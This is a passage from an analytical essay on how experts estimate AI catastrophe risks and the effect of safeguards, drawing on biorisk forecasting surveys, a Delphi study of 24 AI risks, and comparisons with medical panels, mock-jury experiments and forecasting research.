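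Splitting the event into steps can help an expert who can't judge a probability of 0.05% directly. She may be able to say that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of escaping its developer's control, that an escaped model has a 10% chance of gaining serious resources, and that a model with such resources has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The product is 0.05%, and she can also say which step the measure would affect. The form should also discourage answers of exactly zero, for example by offering "less than 1 in a million". Two experts in the nuclear study gave a baseline of zero, and the researchers had to leave them out of the relative figures because a percentage change from zero is undefined.

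### Scoring the questions themselves

Nine hours per person is a lot to ask, so FRI uses conditional trees to find out which questions are worth the effort. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with a forecast of a distant outcome and branches according to whether certain earlier events happen, with a revised forecast at the end of each branch. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the suggestions into 75 questions.

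They scored questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects an answer to change her mind. Let U be the final outcome and c the earlier event. The score is

value = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

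Each possible answer counts toward a question's score according to how far it would move the forecast and how likely it is. A question that would settle U completely gets the highest possible score. For someone who already thinks U has a one-in-a-million chance, even that score is tiny, because she has little left to learn about U. To compare people with different baselines, the researchers divide each score by that person's highest possible score.

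Suppose a forecaster puts U at 10%. One event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 30%. Another has only a 1% chance but would raise it to 90%. A question about the first event gets about 14% of her maximum score, and a question about the second gets about 6%. The second question scores lower because its event is so unlikely, even though that event would be far more alarming.

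Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored on average nine times as high as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. But only eight forecasters took part in this comparison, and one very high score could raise a question's average considerably.

An event can score highly without itself changing the risk, because McCaslin and colleagues did not limit their trees to causes. It may be only a warning sign, just as the audit law in the earlier example was a sign of a careful government. The score can therefore help a government decide which events to watch over the next few years, but to choose between safeguards, the government also needs estimates of what would happen if it imposed them.

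## What probability estimates say about AI safeguards

In two recent studies, experts estimated how likely an AI-related catastrophe is with and without safeguards. One study covered a single harm, a human-caused epidemic, and specified the safeguards. The other covered 24 kinds of risk but let each expert decide what the safeguards would be.

### Safeguards against a human-caused epidemic

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer detailed questions about laboratory work, which might help someone make a dangerous virus. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

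Participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which LLMs had reached certain capabilities by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% in several of them, including one in which a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments.

The researchers used a different scenario to find out what safeguards would do. In it, AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a living influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. With two measures in place, the median fell to 0.4%:

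- a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary, so that outsiders can't download and modify them, along with protection against jailbreaks
- a legal requirement in major economies for companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA to screen their customers and orders

The risk shift is a fall of 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. Since each such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, a fall of that size would save at least 850 lives a year on average. The 1.5% and 0.4% that appear close together in the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* are based on different assumptions about capabilities, so the 1.1-point difference between them is not the risk shift. The 0.85 is a difference between two medians, so it may not match the fall that any one expert expected.

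The 0.3% that the researchers call a baseline is the experts' ordinary forecast, made without supposing anything about capabilities or safeguards. The baseline for judging the safeguards is the 1.25%. The researchers also say that the safeguards bring the risk "close to baseline", but this doesn't mean that almost no danger from AI would remain, because screening DNA orders would also stop some people who never use AI. If the safeguards would lower the risk from 0.3% to 0.2% without the new AI capability, for example, AI would still double the risk in a world with safeguards, from 0.2% to 0.4%.

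The 0.85-point reduction also depends on AI having enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. Someone who gives this a 10% chance of happening by 2028, and ignores any benefit the safeguards would have otherwise, should expect a reduction of only 0.085 points. No company could produce the effect alone, because a developer can protect its own model but can't stop a competitor from publishing a similar one or control who buys DNA.

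### Tests that models passed early

Most of the experts expected LLMs to reach the capabilities in the study between 2030 and 2040. The researchers, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. They thought models had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

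Learning that a model had matched the virologists should have changed the experts' forecasts. An expert who put the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if a model matched the virologists can't have given a match more than a 20% chance, because 0.20 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once she learned that the match had happened, her own answers implied a forecast of 1.5%.

A later survey casts some doubt on whether experts would change their forecasts that much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. The respondents' median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two studies had different samples, and some respondents may not have known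 about o3's result. But the experts in the first study may also have overestimated how much the news would change their minds.

Respondents to the later survey disagreed widely about this risk. A quarter gave a probability of 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200. If the safeguards cut the risk by 68%, the reduction would be 0.0034 percentage points from the 0.005% estimate and 0.68 points from the 1% estimate. The 95% intervals in the first study's chart describe uncertainty about the median expert's answer, and individual experts' answers can vary far more than that.

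Parry and colleagues ran their survey alongside a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use LLMs from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group to complete the three main tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the LLM group completed them, so the LLMs did not measurably help. Superforecasters came closest (8% and 16%), and virologists were furthest off (30% and 40%).

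After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who took a second survey lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak, 30 left them unchanged, and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. I think this modest change was reasonable. The percentages appear to represent five successes out of 76 people and four out of 77, and a trial with so few successes could easily miss a real effect. Newer models may also be more helpful. When respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the others succeeded, their median forecast rose to 0.7%.

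The trial suggests that a model can match virologists on a written test without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory. If so, the virology test is a poor guide to when safeguards begin to matter. The safeguards scenario avoids this problem because its premise is that non-experts can make the virus, but judging by the trial, models in mid-2025 were far from giving half of them that ability.

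*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the same kind of risk from its parts, for attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti estimated how many people could make a virus, how many of those would escape detection, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. He then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise influenza and helped them plan an attack. With no further safeguards, his estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave median estimates of 0.1% without this AI help and 0.6% with it.

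These figures are close to the institute's, but they aren't independent confirmation because Righetti used its survey as one of his sources. His 90% range for the scenario with AI is also very wide, from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals his central estimate for the scenario without AI.

### Twenty-four risks and an unspecified remedy

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covered a much wider range of harms, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and job losses. For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed specifically at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks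 from AI".

The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for five of the risks. The relative cuts are calculated from these rounded figures.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
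| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems have abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that companies or states racing one another release unsafe systems. Eighteen of the 24 risks had an estimated probability of catastrophe of at least 10% under business as usual. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

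Nobody told the experts which efforts to imagine, so one may have pictured voluntary testing by companies and another licences, inspections and an international treaty. Saeri and colleagues say they kept the description short on purpose, because a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored respondents on a number whose practical meaning they couldn't judge. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages of policies, which makes the comparison between the scenarios less precise.

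Another problem is that the second scenario's wording nearly assumes that the mitigations work, since an effort that doesn't reduce a risk can't be a cost-effective way to address it. An expert who thought that no affordable measure would help could have given the same figures for both scenarios, but the wording discouraged that answer. Experts consistently expected less harm in the second scenario, with statistically significant reductions in severity for all 24 risks, but so would anyone who took its description at face value. The sizes of the reductions are therefore more informative than the fact that they occurred.

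The largest falls, in percentage points, were mostly for risks with high starting estimates. Experts may have thought these risks easier to reduce, or they may have had in mind measures already under way. But a risk that starts at 21% also has more room to fall than one that starts at 8%, and Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations.

Comparing relative cuts reduces the effect of different starting points. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about as many points as the one for dangerous capabilities despite starting 5 points lower, so having more room to fall can't explain its larger relative cut. Experts may have lowered it so much because the scenario already assumes part of the reduction. If governments and companies are all making sensible efforts to address risks from AI, they have presumably already eased off the race to some extent. The estimates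 also come from different people, since experts rated only the risks they knew about, and between 34 and 163 of them rated each one.

### What the catastrophe figures include

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the researchers gave dangerous capabilities a 12% chance of producing a catastrophe by 2030 "with mitigation efforts" and a more than 20% chance without them. It described a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harms on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The 12% therefore includes outcomes other than a million deaths, and experts who gave the same figure may have expected quite different events.

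Neither scenario is a forecast. Governments will probably make some additional effort, but not every worthwhile one, so the experts' actual expectations, which the study didn't measure, may lie between the two figures.

The form may also have raised the lowest estimates. Someone distributing 100 points across five boxes can easily put 5 in the last one to mean "unlikely", whereas experts in the biorisk study gave answers as low as a few tenths of a per cent. This could partly explain why all 24 risks stayed above 5%, including milder-sounding ones such as exposure to toxic content. This effect probably matters less for dangerous capabilities, where the average was much higher.

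The figures are also averages, not medians, so a few very worried experts can raise them a lot. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities under business as usual, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes only the uncertainty in the average.

Several features of the sample could have raised the estimates. Some experts nominated themselves, and the researchers warn that such people may worry about AI more than other experts do. Experts also rated only their own areas, which may have had a similar effect because people who choose to study a danger often think it serious. Saeri and colleagues note that the estimates were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. This gives some support for their general scale, but a factor of ten is larger than the effect of the mitigations on any risk in the table.

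The experts also chose the three risks that most concerned them, and this time everyone considered the whole list. The most frequent choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralisation (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer share basic facts (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

If each respondent chose three of the 24 risks, each risk would be chosen by 12.5% of respondents on average. Even the most common concern was chosen by only about twice that share. Some risks ranked very differently as concerns than they did by severity. Overreliance on AI was the eighth most common concern but ranked twentieth by severity. Competitive dynamics was among the five most severe risks but not among the five most common concerns.

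One possible reason is that experts had to judge risks outside their own fields and picked those they had heard most about. They may also have cared about harms that the severity scale didn't cover well. But some differences in severity rank are too small to matter. The five most severe risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, so their order could easily have been different.

Ranking risks by severity also gives a different order from ranking them by probability of catastrophe. "False or misleading information" was among the five most severe risks and AI misalignment was not, even though misalignment had the higher estimated probability of catastrophe (about 17%, compared with 12.8%). A risk can have a high average severity because experts expect it to cause substantial but not catastrophic harm.

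### A shift that depends on the pace of AI

A survey can also compare two probabilities without asking about any safeguard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of its expert panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They considered one scenario in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median experts' answers.

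| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is 12.5 times as high, a difference of less than 1 percentage point.

The estimates are much lower than those in the Delphi study mainly because the event is much worse. Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, while $100 billion in financial losses counted as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. According to the institute, people reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI would account for only part of it. The panel's median expert put the probability of a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at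 62% by 2050.

Slower progress itself probably accounts for some of the fall from 10% to 2%, since respondents argued that faster progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. But the estimates may also depend on whether AI progresses slowly because the research is hard or because governments force companies to stop. In the second case, some developers might continue in secret, or companies might race ahead once the restrictions ended. An expert who imagined the first case when she gave her 2% might give a higher figure for the second.

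A policy would also be unlikely to guarantee slow progress in place of rapid progress. If it shifted 10 percentage points of probability from the rapid scenario to the slow one and had no other effect on risk, the expected reduction in risk by 2100 would be 0.10 × (10 − 2), or 0.8 percentage points. A government using the panel's figures this way would need a separate estimate of how much the policy slows progress.

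In the panel's one forecast about policy, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts who think a restriction is likely may still disagree about how much it would reduce the risk. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this as restricting a first release, because the models were already out.

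### Which practices have estimates

None of these studies separately estimates how much third-party audits, red teaming or staged deployment would change the risk. The table lists the nearest estimate for each of seven practices from the 2023 agreement survey.

| Practice | Nearest probability estimate |
|---|---|
| Safety restrictions on deployed models | Part of the biorisk package, as protection against jailbreaks |
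| No open-sourcing unless shown to be safe | Part of the biorisk package, as a requirement to keep models proprietary |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Risk if models reach certain capabilities, but not the effect of testing for them |
| Pausing development | Risk under slow and rapid progress, but not the effect of a pause |
| Third-party model audits | None |
| External red teaming | None |
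| Staged deployment | None |

The nuclear study includes a separate estimate for one AI measure, a framework and moratorium for the use of AI in nuclear command systems. But that measure restricts governments, while the 2023 survey was about what AI companies should do.

The Delphi figures can't supply the missing estimates. They would set an upper limit on how much audits reduce a risk only if every expert had included audits in the package and thought that nothing else in it raised the risk. In that case, audits alone shouldn't reduce the risk by more than the whole package. Saeri and colleagues say they didn't ask which mitigations would work or which ones anyone should implement.

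MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a website about the Delphi study, says that experts "point to three implications", including that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. The experts did give developers and governments the most responsibility for addressing the risks, but those ratings are judgements about who should act. Saeri and colleagues' case for enforcement may be sound, but they base it on the incentives companies face rather than on any estimate of how much enforcement would lower the probability of a catastrophe.

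Separate estimates are scarce partly because they require so many questions. Asking for the probability of each of the Delphi study's 24 risks with each of Uuk and colleagues' 27 measures in place would take 648 answers, in addition to the baselines. Saeri and colleagues were already worried about burdening their respondents, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on how effective and tractable different mitigations are.

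A smaller study could begin with practices whose effects depend on a safeguard that experts have already assessed. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities reduces risk mainly by making someone more likely to adopt safeguards, so a rough estimate is

reduction from testing = increase in the chance of safeguards × reduction from the safeguards

In the biorisk scenario, the safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points. If governments and companies would adopt them 50% of the time without testing and 80% of the time after tests revealed the danger, testing would reduce the risk by 0.30 × 0.85, or about 0.26 points. The 50% and 80% are invented, but experts could estimate the real figures. People who have watched companies respond to worrying test results might do this better than virologists.

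## Evidence on how the two methods compare

In their AI surveys, Schuett, Uuk, Saeri and their colleagues never asked the same experts both to rate a practice and to estimate how much it would lower a named risk. A rating survey and a probability survey may therefore seem to disagree only because different people answered them. Williams and colleagues came closer in their nuclear study, where experts ranked a test ban slightly above an AI framework even though they expected the framework to cut the risk by twice as much. Medical researchers have had the same panels of doctors judge the same operations by both methods.

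### Doctors who answered both ways

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's largest artery, where it runs through the belly. A burst aneurysm is usually fatal, but surgery to repair an aneurysm can also kill. In *Expert panel assessment of appropriateness of abdominal aortic aneurysm surgery* (1998), nine panel members used a nine-point scale to rate how appropriate surgery would be in 120 scenarios where the aneurysm had not burst. They also estimated the probability of death from any cause within five years, both for patients without surgery and for those who had survived the first 30 days after it.

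The researchers used these estimates to calculate a risk shift, the change in the probability of death due to surgery. They counted surgery as appropriate if it lowered the probability by more than 5 percentage points, equivocal if it lowered it by 0 to 5 points, and inappropriate if it raised the probability.

| Category | Share of scenarios, by overall rating | Share of scenarios, by probability estimates |
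|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 36% | 49% |
| Equivocal | 22% | 12% |
| Inappropriate | 43% | 39% |

The totals look fairly similar, but the two methods often put the same scenario in different categories. The researchers measured this with kappa, a statistic that corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.28. With totals like those in the table, chance alone would produce a match on 37% of judgements, so the methods matched on about 55% if this is the ordinary, unweighted kappa. The same totals would have allowed a match on up to 87%. Comparing only the totals would therefore miss most of the disagreement, and only totals are available when two surveys use different respondents.

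The 95% interval for kappa, 0.23 to 0.32, is about as narrow as it would be if all 1,080 judgements (nine doctors each judging 120 scenarios) were independent. Nine doctors can't give that many independent judgements, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The study's explanation for the disagreement between the methods is that the panellists' overall ratings seem to have included how much they valued the possible outcomes, although the ratings were based on a review of evidence about survival. A doctor might believe that surgery lowers a frail patient's risk of death by 6 percentage points and still call it inappropriate because recovery takes months. The researchers' 5-point cut-off may also have contributed. A panellist who thinks an operation should save at least one patient in ten will disagree with that cut-off, even if her rating follows her own estimates exactly.

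Panels of this kind often use the RAND/UCLA method, a standard procedure for rating medical treatments. As *Management of Children with Acute Asthma Attack* explains, the method counts a treatment as appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by a wide enough margin, leaving out costs. The rating is therefore closer to a judgment of effectiveness than to an endorsement. If doctors' values affect even these ratings, AI experts' values probably affect their answers at least as much when they are asked what companies should do.

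Oddone, Samsa and Matchar (1994), in *Global Judgments versus Decision-model-facilitated Judgments*, found a much closer match. Their nine panellists gave overall ratings for 17 kinds of patient who might have surgery to clear an artery in the neck and so prevent a stroke. The panellists also estimated the probability of each outcome and gave it a "utility", a number for how good or bad it would be. The researchers could then calculate an expected utility for each kind of patient by multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility and adding up the results.

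The panel's median ratings and median expected utilities put the 17 patients in nearly the same order (the rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). But the expected utilities were generally higher than the ratings, by amounts that varied from one panellist to another.

The results of the two studies are reasonably consistent. Oddone and colleagues included the doctors' values in the calculation, while the aneurysm researchers counted only deaths. If values caused the mismatch over aneurysms, including them should improve the match. The 0.88 is also a rank correlation between medians. Medians cancel much of each doctor's error, and a rank correlation isn't lowered when one method gives uniformly higher scores. However, seventeen patients is a small number, and the two panels judged different operations.

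In both studies, the doctors supplied both the ratings and the estimates, so neither study could show whether the doctors' beliefs were correct. *Expert panel vs decision-analysis recommendations for postdischarge coronary angiography after myocardial infarction* (Kuntz, Tsevat and colleagues) compared a panel's ratings with the results of an independent mathematical model. The panel rated whether it was appropriate to examine the heart's arteries in the weeks after a heart attack, and the model calculated the benefit of doing so in quality-adjusted life-years (years of life, with years in poor health counting for less). Across 36 scenarios, the rank correlation between the ratings and the calculated benefit was 0.58. The median benefit was 0.59 quality-adjusted life-years in scenarios where the panel rated the procedure appropriate and 0.24 where it rated the procedure inappropriate.

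The panel had therefore separated larger benefits from smaller ones, but patients in the "inappropriate" scenarios still gained about three months of healthy life, roughly 40% as much as in the appropriate ones. In several of the inappropriate scenarios, treatment also cost no more per year gained than treatments that doctors generally recommend.

Normand, Landrum and Guadagnoli (2001) checked ratings of the same procedure, done before patients left hospital, against outcomes for 19,568 American patients. They compared similar patients who did and did not have the procedure. Three-year survival was 17.6 percentage points higher with the procedure among patients for whom experts rated it necessary, and 8.8 points higher among those for whom they rated it uncertain. The procedure was not assigned at random, so some of the apparent benefit may come from doctors choosing healthier patients. Still,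 the patients for whom experts rated it necessary seemed to benefit most. The ratings gave little idea of the size of the benefit, since few readers would guess that "uncertain" could mean nearly nine extra survivors per hundred patients.

AI experts' ratings probably follow expected risk reduction less closely than medical panels' ratings follow expected benefit. The medical panels judged a wide range of cases, including some in which they thought surgery would do more harm than good, and cases that differ greatly are easier to rank. Researchers compiled the AI lists from proposals that somebody already considered sensible, and the ceiling effect removed much of the remaining variation. The medical panels also had patient records and previous studies to draw on.

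### Shared outrage, scattered dollars

People can agree on a rating and still give very different numbers. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) showed this in an experiment on punitive damages, which a court makes a wrongdoer pay as punishment, on top of compensating the victim. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment for an audience of lawyers. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each to act as mock jurors. Exxon, which could itself face such awards, funded the work.

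The researchers wrote ten cases in which a customer sued a company over an injury. Mock jurors rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and how severely it should be punished, on scales from 0 to 6, or decided how many dollars it should pay. Jurors broadly agreed in their ratings, and the ranking of the cases was much the same among men and women, rich and poor, and white, black and Hispanic respondents. The dollar awards were erratic, even when the researchers combined individual answers into artificial juries of twelve, which should have smoothed out some of the differences.

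Sunstein (2025), in *Noisy Law*, explains the contrast by the type of scale. A category scale has a top and a bottom, with words to describe its points. A magnitude scale, such as dollars, starts at zero and has no upper limit. People using a magnitude scale need a "modulus", a reference value that gives the numbers a common meaning, for example "a typical case of negligence deserves $1 million". Without one, each person makes up a private reference. Suppose three jurors all think that case B deserves twice the punishment of case A:

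| Juror | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | $1 million | $2 million |
| 3 | $10 million | $20 million |

They agree completely about how the cases compare, but their awards for case A differ by a factor of 100. Loudness ratings follow the same pattern. In an example from Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, if one listener rates two sounds 10 and 15, another who rates the first sound 100 will probably rate the second about 150.

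The end points of the 0–6 scale give jurors a common reference, as a modulus does, because everyone knows that 6 is the maximum. But a maximum also limits how far apart two answers can be. A juror who wants to bankrupt the company and one who wants a painful fine may both choose 6. The similar rankings suggest that some of the consensus on the bounded scale was real, but some may have come from fitting different opinions into seven numbers.

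Awards look more orderly on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount by ten. Sunstein and colleagues accept evidence from real trials that the facts of a case predict the logarithm of the award fairly well, but they respond that companies pay in dollars. A juror who says $10 million instead of $1 million is only one step higher on this scale, yet the defendant owes $9 million more.

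People in the experiment who judged a case without others to compare it with tended to place it near the middle of the scale, though this effect was smaller. A survey that showed each expert only one AI practice might therefore make the practices look more alike than the experts think they are.

### Do probabilities behave like dollars?

Probability estimates for rare catastrophes fall almost entirely within the bottom few per cent, but within that range they can differ by factors of hundreds. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for a major human-caused outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%. If the survey had used a five-point scale of likelihood, most of these forecasters would probably have chosen "very unlikely", and the survey would have reported a consensus.

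That consensus would have hidden a serious disagreement. If an outbreak would kill a million people, a 0.005% probability means 50 expected deaths and a 1% probability means 10,000.

Jurors have no shared standard for converting outrage into dollars, so those who name different sums may not disagree about anything. Forecasters' probabilities do have a shared meaning, since 1% means one occurrence in a hundred similar situations. An expert who says 1% and another who says 0.005% have therefore made incompatible claims, whether or not they have an intuitive sense of the difference.

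In practice, some of the spread in probability estimates could still come from private scales. One person's "tiny chance" becomes 1% when she has to write a number and another's becomes 0.01%. Suppose that such a habit multiplies both of an expert's answers by the same factor k, that B is the baseline she would give without the habit, and that she expects a measure to remove a share f of the risk. Then

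risk reduction in percentage points = k × B × f

relative cut = (k × B × f) / (k × B) = f

The factor k changes the reduction in percentage points but cancels out of the relative reduction. This may partly explain why experts and superforecasters in the nuclear study disagreed widely about the size of the risk but gave fairly similar estimates of the share that policies would remove.

The same pattern would appear if the experts had no private scales and simply disagreed about the danger of nuclear war. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give half the experts a list of familiar yearly risks, such as the chance of dying in a car crash, before asking for any estimates. If their answers were closer together than the other half's, private scales were probably causing some of the spread. The list might also act as an anchor, so researchers should vary the examples between experts.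 If the average estimate moved with the examples, the apparent agreement would be an effect of anchoring.

Verbal scales don't avoid the problem entirely. Sunstein suggests that legal decisions about whether a risk is "significant" or "unreasonable" may vary without justification. The word "effectively" causes the same difficulty in effectiveness ratings.

### Can experts predict how large an effect will be?

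How researchers phrase the question hardly matters if experts can't predict effects at all. Psychologists and economists have tested whether they can by asking for forecasts before running an experiment. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how well 15 methods, some using pay and others using psychology, would motivate people to work harder at a task.

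The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. Some of this advantage is arithmetic. For any set of forecasts,

(group average − truth)² = average of (forecast − truth)² − average of (forecast − group average)²

If the true effect is 10 and three people forecast 6, 9 and 18, their average forecast is 11. The individual forecasts have an average squared error of 27, but the average forecast has a squared error of 1, because the two forecasts that are too low largely offset the one that is too high.

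Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share. Before the laboratory trial of AI assistance for novices, the median virologist, biosecurity expert and superforecaster all expected the AI group to do clearly better, but it did not. Experts who estimate the effect of AI safeguards may also share errors, because they have often read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues.

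DellaVigna and Pope also found that experts as a group predicted the size of treatment effects more accurately than non-experts, but were no better at ranking the treatments. A survey that asks only for a ranking may therefore miss some of what experts know. Academic rank, citations, field and experience with the setting didn't predict which experts would be accurate, which is a reason not to give more weight to the most eminent people on an AI panel.

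A much larger experiment, a megastudy, gave a less encouraging result. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a field experiment that tests many treatments at once in one large sample, using the same objective measure of success. According to *Megastudies*, a review of the approach, 30 scientists from 15 American universities designed 54 interventions to get the experiment's 61,293 participants to exercise more. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) reports that 45% of the interventions significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one offered a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% of the interventions had a measurable effect after the four-week programme ended.

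Impartial judges failed to predict which interventions would work best. Each design team presumably endorsed its own intervention, at least as worth trying, yet more than half of the interventions produced no statistically significant increase. Some of those may have had a small effect that the experiment missed.

Why did forecasters do well on one experiment and badly on the other? They may have found it easier to predict the effects of different rates of pay than to choose between several dozen clever prompts and rewards. Similar effects are also hard to rank because chance affects the measured results. If the true effects differ with a standard deviation of s and the measurements have a typical error of e, the correlation between a perfect forecaster's predictions and the results would be about

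√(s² / (s² + e²))

This is only 0.71 when s and e are equal, even though the forecaster has made no mistakes. The judges in the gym study may have been somewhat more accurate than they appeared.

Experts chose nearly all AI safety practices, like the gym interventions, because they seemed promising. Someone who can tell that audits do more good than a safety poster may still be unable to tell whether audits do more good than red teaming.

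Forecasters can also be wrong about whether a result will hold elsewhere. In *Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2022), the same two economists repeated their experiment with changes to the participants, the task and the measure of output. The original results replicated almost perfectly and were the same across demographic groups, so they were more stable than the experts had expected. But they were quite different when the task and the measure of output changed, mostly because the new task made the results noisier. The experts' forecasts of stability were not very informative overall. Anyone estimating the effect of an AI audit has to extrapolate in a similar way, from evidence about today's models, or audits in other industries, to systems that nobody has built yet.

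All of these forecasts had answers within months, and researchers could compare them with a control group. Catastrophe estimates cannot be scored this way. Suppose the true yearly probability of a disaster is 0.3%, and one expert says 0.3% while another says 0.1%. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier discussion of conditional trees, each year's outcome would favour the first expert by an average of only 0.0013 nats. It would take about 2,300 independent years for the observed record to become 20 times as likely under the first expert's forecast as under the second's.

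Even that would test only one of her two answers. If a country requires audits, nobody can observe how many catastrophes it would have had without them, so neither her baseline nor her risk shift can be scored. Good forecasts of how hard people will work at a task show that experts can sometimes predict the effects of an intervention, but not that the same experts could predict a fall from 0.3% to 0.2% in the chance of an epidemic.

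### The dispute over false precision

Some critics would go further and say that experts should not put numbers on such risks at all. Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, traces the idea to 1921, when the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight independently distinguished risk from uncertainty. We can calculate the probability of a risk, such as a throw of dice, but under uncertainty there is, in Keynes's words, "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The first catastrophe caused by a new kind of AI system seems a good candidate for uncertainty in this sense.

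On this view, an estimate that safeguards would lower a risk by 0.85 percentage points is a hunch stated to two decimal places. The expert may know how uncertain it is, but other people tend to leave out the uncertainty when they repeat the figure. If a journalist quotes the median and an official puts it into a spreadsheet, two policies may soon look different because one scored 0.85 and the other 0.7. An answer of "somewhat agree" is easier to recognize as an opinion.

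Supporters of numerical estimates usually reply that the uncertainty remains even if experts leave out the number. A government that requires an expensive audit has decided that the benefit is probably worth the cost, so it has already judged the size of the benefit, at least roughly. Writing down the estimate lets other people challenge it. For example, when AI models matched the virologists in 2025, readers could see that the experts' earlier answers implied a forecast of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Readers could not have found an inconsistency like this in answers of "strongly agree", whatever happened later.

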